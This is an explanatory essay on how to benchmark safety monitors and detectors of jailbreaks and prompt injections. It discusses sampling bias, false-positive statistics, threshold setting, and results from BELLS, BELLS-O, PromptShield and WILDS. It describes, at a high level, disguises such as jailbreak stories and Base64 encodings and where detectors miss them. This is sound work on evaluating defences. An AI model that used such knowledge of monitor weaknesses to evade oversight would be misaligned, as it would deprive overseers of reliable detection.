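Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, counted methodological faults in 30 papers from four leading security conferences. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 27 papers (90%). Data snooping, meaning the use of information that a deployed system wouldn't have, was at least partly present in 22 (73%). Snooping includes tuning on the test set and using knowledge of it to clean the data, as well as time leaks, so the share of papers with time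 leaks could be well below 73%. The team chose the papers to cover a range of topics, so the sample isn't random.

One of the team's experiments shows how much sampling bias can matter. They trained and tested the DREBIN malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play too, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google Play was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless.

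*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on language models, found similar problems. The researchers checked 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine mistakes, and every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the mistakes the researchers found.

### What a benchmark should contain

| What to supply | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The date of each conversation and of its label | Testing on later data, with a gap for late labels |
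| The source of each case, including any model that wrote it | Holding out whole sources |
| The attack template, request and family | Testing on new attacks, and separate recall for each family |
| Coded conversation and account identities | Keeping related cases together, and error rates per conversation or account |
| A large pool of ordinary harmless conversations | Measuring low false positive rates |
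| Each annotator's label and confidence | Finding out how much doubtful cases affect the results |
| A rule for setting the threshold before the test | Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm budget |
| A later test period that stays private and is replaced regularly | Limiting leaks and tuning to the test |

The pool of harmless conversations has to be large because a good detector raises few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless conversations produce about ten alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the interval narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

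Arp and colleagues warn against removing cases with uncertain labels from the test data. Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 clearly harmful conversations, 100 of 10,000 clearly harmless ones and 80 of 200 uncertain ones. Discarding the uncertain cases gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Counting them all as harmful lowers recall to 82%, and counting them all as harmless raises the false positive rate to 1.8%. A benchmark should report all these figures.

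Detectors score conversations on different scales, so each needs its own threshold. A benchmark can supply harmless calibration conversations and a rule for setting the threshold, such as a false positive rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. Each team then sets its threshold before submitting its detector. The results should include the realised false positive rate divided by its target, the measure Shire and Kim use for frozen thresholds. With a 0.1% target, a value of 3 means that the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless conversations.

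The final test has to stay private because published test cases end up in training data. Evertz and colleagues added 20% of a test set to the fine-tuning data, and F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety classifiers and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts. The paper describes this drop as a possible sign of contamination, but the new prompts may simply have been harder.

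Even a private test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If 20 equally good detectors each have a true recall of 90%, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 92.5% on a test of 500 attacks by luck alone. A team that submits 20 versions of one detector can also benefit from luck, but less, because the versions would share many errors. The organisers should therefore limit submissions and replace the test period regularly. Each time they replace it, they should also run a few old detectors on the new period. If all of these do worse than before, the new cases are probably harder.

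### Separate scores for ordinary traffic and stress tests

A random sample of ordinary traffic gives an estimate of the false alarm rate in routine use, but it contains too few attacks to find a monitor's weaknesses. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 conversations includes about 100 harmful ones. A type of attack that makes up 1% of harmful conversations would appear once on average, and 37% of such samples wouldn't include it at all.

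A stress test fills this gap with deliberately collected attacks and hard negatives, so its false positive rate can't predict a reviewer's workload. The two parts should use the same frozen threshold, but averaging their scores would give a number that depends mainly on the size of each part.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much a combined score could hide. For each of two text classifiers, it reports the share of harmful prompts blocked minus the share of harmless prompts blocked. With ordinary harmless prompts, the difference was 87 percentage points for the first classifier and 80 for the second. The first therefore looks slightly better in routine use, although the gap could be due to chance with about 100 prompts in each set. With hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks, the second was far better, scoring 71 points to the first's 22.

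The negatives in an attack dataset can also include attacks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests detectors of attacks that build up over several messages. Many negatives in one of its datasets are direct attacks in a single message, so flagging them isn't a false alarm in the usual sense. The paper therefore measures false alarms separately, on about 1,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. One detector flagged 11.6% of these with a threshold set on the first version of the attack data, and 20.0% with a threshold set on a paraphrased version. Both rates may be too low, because the researchers removed conversations containing words associated with unsafe content.

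### BELLS: harmfulness and disguise

BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates how harmful a request is from how heavily it is disguised. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) collected 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. They then made more than 5,000 disguised versions using jailbreak stories, encodings such as Base64, and an automated attack. A detector that reacts only to the disguise will miss direct harmful requests and flag disguised harmless ones.

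In January and February 2025, the team tested specialised products against general language models that they had simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Five of the results were:

| System | Direct harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
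| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper's own summary table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round, and the table above corrects this. The paper's results for each type of harm show LLM Guard catching almost no direct harmful prompts, which fits the 0.2%. The scores don't change, because both detection rates have the same weight:

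BELLS score = ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ¼ × recall on direct prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate).

A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5, as does one that flags everything, so LLM Guard's 0.700 is a poor result. The formula also gives one percentage point of false positives the same weight as one point of recall on both kinds of attack. In a million conversations with a base rate of 0.1%, an extra point of recall catches ten more harmful conversations, while an extra point of false positives adds 9,990 false alarms. Few developers would choose exactly this trade-off, so the separate rates are more useful than the score.

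The main finding, that general models beat specialised products, was convincing for the systems tested. But the benchmark included only 330 harmless direct prompts, mostly from one dataset, and GPT-4 had helped label the data on which it ranked first.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, qualified the finding. It tested 33 systems, with separate leaderboards for direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. On direct requests, Qwen3Guard, a specialised classifier, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, while the best general model caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. General models still did better on jailbreaks. Their median false positive rate on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. Lakera Guard, a specialised detector, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged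 81.9% of those harmless requests.

That 81.9% is a stress-test result. It doesn't predict Lakera Guard's false alarm rate in normal use, because ordinary users rarely put a harmless question inside a jailbreak template. Some developers would want an alarm when this happens, since the user may be testing the template before asking for something harmful. Waibl and colleagues count the alarm as an error because they label prompts by whether the request is harmful.

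The direct-request test has the opposite limitation. It contains 300 harmless prompts, chosen to be unambiguous, and the team ran each system on them five times. Repeated runs show whether a verdict is stable but don't increase the number of prompts tested. Even if real traffic were equally easy to classify, a system with no false alarms on 300 prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%.

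The team also found that a model can do better on text written by a related model. A small Mistral model scored about 97% in an early run, when another Mistral model had written the synthetic cases. After a different model paraphrased those cases, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. A benchmark should therefore record which model wrote each case.

### PromptShield and WILDS

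*PromptShield* is a benchmark for detecting prompt injections. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) point out that people who chat directly with a model have little reason to inject instructions into their own prompts. A model provider's detector still has to read all those chats, so they are a large source of possible false alarms. The benchmark combines chats with requests from applications, and uses different datasets for training and testing.

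| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |

Choosing by AUROC would favour DeBERTa over FLAN-T5-base and Prompt Guard over InjecGuard, although FLAN-T5-base and InjecGuard each catch far more attacks than their counterparts at a 1% false positive rate.

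Jacob and colleagues set each threshold on the test data and write that, in retrospect, they should have used the validation data. The same four injection methods appear in both the training and test data, with different wording, so the results mostly measure detection of familiar methods in new material. The real chats in the test set include only first messages, and the team removed toxic ones, so they are cleaner than ordinary traffic. The test set has about 24,000 cases, so a false positive rate of 0.05% means at most 12 false alarms.

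*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a more general template for testing under naturally occurring changes. It has ten datasets in which every example is labelled with its domain, such as a hospital, a user or a region. In most of the datasets, the test domains do not appear in the training data. A tumour detector's accuracy fell from 93.2% on its training hospitals to 70.3% on a new one. A classifier of toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on the combination of label and demographic group where it did worst.

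Developers of safety benchmarks could copy two features of WILDS. First, its validation data usually come from domains that are in neither the training nor the test data, so researchers can choose settings for unfamiliar data without using the test domains. Second, where possible, it tests two models on the same domains, one trained without data from those domains and one trained with it. The difference in performance then can't come from the test domains being harder.

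Koh and colleagues chose datasets where performance dropped sharply, so WILDS can't show how often a change of domain hurts performance. They left out several changes over time in Amazon and Yelp reviews because the drops were modest. They also excluded settings such as fraud and malware, where people adapt to the detector. *Wild-Time* (2022) adds seven datasets that change over time.

Compared with the specification, each design has a different gap:

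| Benchmark | How it separates training from test data | Harmless cases | Threshold | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLS | Supplies no training data | 330 direct prompts | Each system's own verdict | No sample of ordinary traffic |
| BELLS-O | Supplies no training data | 300 direct prompts, plus disguised ones | Each system's own verdict | No real traffic or long conversations |
| PromptShield | By dataset | Filtered chats and application requests | Set on test data | Familiar injection methods |
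| JailbreaksOverTime | By time | 19,650 real chatbot queries | Compared at set false positive rates | Mostly simulated, repeated attacks |
| Fomin's collection | By dataset | Curated datasets | Fixed at 0.5 | No split by time |
| WILDS | Mostly by domain, sometimes by time | Few tasks concern safety | Varies by task | No adapting attackers |

None of them combines a large sample of ordinary traffic with a private test period that someone regularly replaces.

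### Objections to realistic benchmarks

Companies can't publish their users' conversations, but they can run other teams' detectors on their own traffic and publish the counts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) offers a partial model. It tests a filter on private production traffic and then on separately reproduced attacks, to check that the filter's gains aren't peculiar to that traffic. A company could share the reproduced attacks with outside researchers even if it kept the traffic private. But the paper's metric is F1, and readers can't work out from F1 alone how many ordinary conversations the filter would block. Probes are also impractical to share, because each works only with the activations of one particular model.

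Public chat logs are an alternative to current traffic, but they are older and come from different users. OpenAI's forecasts of its models' misbehaviour were less accurate with public logs than with recent ChatGPT traffic. A less accurate estimate may be good enough to decide which of two detectors to try first, but not how many reviewers to hire. Testing on several public logs and reporting each result separately at least shows how much the false positive rate varies between them.

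To measure a monitor's false positive rate on realistic traffic, annotators only have to read the conversations it flags. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones, and a monitor flags 90 of those and 100 harmless ones. Treating every flag as a false alarm would give a rate of 0.19%. Reading the 190 flagged conversations corrects this to 0.1%, and counting the ten missed harmful conversations as harmless barely affects the result. To test several monitors, annotators can read every conversation that at least one of them flags. This method doesn't measure recall, which requires a separate collection of attacks or a much larger audit.

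A test faithful to one deployment may not fit another, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Meta reported that its Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but it caught 12.8% on PromptShield. Both figures can be right for their own data. A benchmark can't represent every deployment, but its developers can publish results in enough detail for readers to adapt them.

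### Publishing results that others can recompute

Many published results are too coarse to compare defences. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares reports on six defences and finds usable false positive rates in only three. Each of these rates depends on a different condition, such as the threshold or the underlying model, so readers can't compare them.

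A benchmark should publish the number of cases and the number flagged for every combination of class, period and source. Readers can then weight each source by its share of their own traffic. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives enough detail to do this for harmless prompts. The classifier Llama Guard flagged 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.37%) and 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous (2.20%). The combined rate of 1.83% applies only to a service where 55% of harmless prompts sound dangerous. If 2% do, the rate is

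0.98 × 1.37% + 0.02 × 2.20% = 1.38%.

With an assumed recall of 90% and a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 6.1% instead of 4.7%. This estimate is uncertain because with 11 alarms, the true alarm rate on ordinary instructions could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.4%.

Recall can be reweighted the same way, using each attack family's share of the expected attacks. If results are reported by month, a developer who updates a monitor every quarter can ignore those from after the first three months. Reweighting can't estimate performance on a language or attack that is missing from the benchmark, and it assumes that data from each source looks the same in the benchmark as in the reader's traffic.

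Counts are also better than rounded percentages. On a balanced test, a reader can calculate the false positive rate *f* from recall *t* and precision *p*:

*f* = *t* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If a report gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the false positive rate *f* is about 0.9%. But a precision reported as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5% before rounding, so *f* could be from 0.45% to 1.37%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would then be between 6% and 17%.

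### Reading a published claim

Suppose a company advertises a detector with "AUROC 0.99 on a balanced random split". On data like the test set, that score guarantees a recall of at least 80% at a 5% false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, recall could be anything from zero to 100%, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% could be anything from zero to 9.1%.

A buyer who wants to monitor whole conversations could ask the following questions, in this order. The answers are invented:

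| Question | Company's answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| What did the detector judge, and what counted as harmful? | Single messages that broke any rule | In ten-message conversations, the false positive rate could be up to ten times higher. |
| Where did the cases come from? | Jailbreaks from one archive, harmless messages from another | The detector may have learned to recognise the archives. |
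| What is the AUROC on later conversations from new sources? | 0.95 | This replaces 0.99 as the estimate for new data. |
| What is the recall there, on whole conversations, at a threshold set in advance? | 70%, with 1% false positives | The buyer can now estimate the number of alarms. |
| How common are harmful conversations in the buyer's traffic? | The buyer estimates 0.1% | In a million conversations, 700 alarms would be true and 9,990 false, a precision of 6.5%. |
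| How many independent harmless conversations were in that test? | 200, with two false alarms | The true false positive rate could be 0.1% to 3.6%, and precision 2% to 37%. |
| Has anyone tried to evade the detector? | No | The 70% applies only to attackers who don't adapt. |

The order matters because each answer can make later ones irrelevant. For example, if the company's definition of harm doesn't cover what the buyer wants to catch, even an excellent result on later data is of little use.

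If the company won't answer, the buyer can't recover the missing figures from the AUROC. Recall at a low false positive rate depends on the shape of the ROC curve, and the realised false positive rate depends on how the company set the threshold. The confidence interval depends on the number of independent cases. No formula converts a random-split result into one for later months or new sources, because the difference depends on how the data change. The buyer can estimate the base rate, but also needs recall and the false positive rate to calculate precision.

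The buyer could still ask for a trial, run the detector silently on a week of traffic to measure its alarm rate and precision, and test its recall on attacks that the company hasn't seen.
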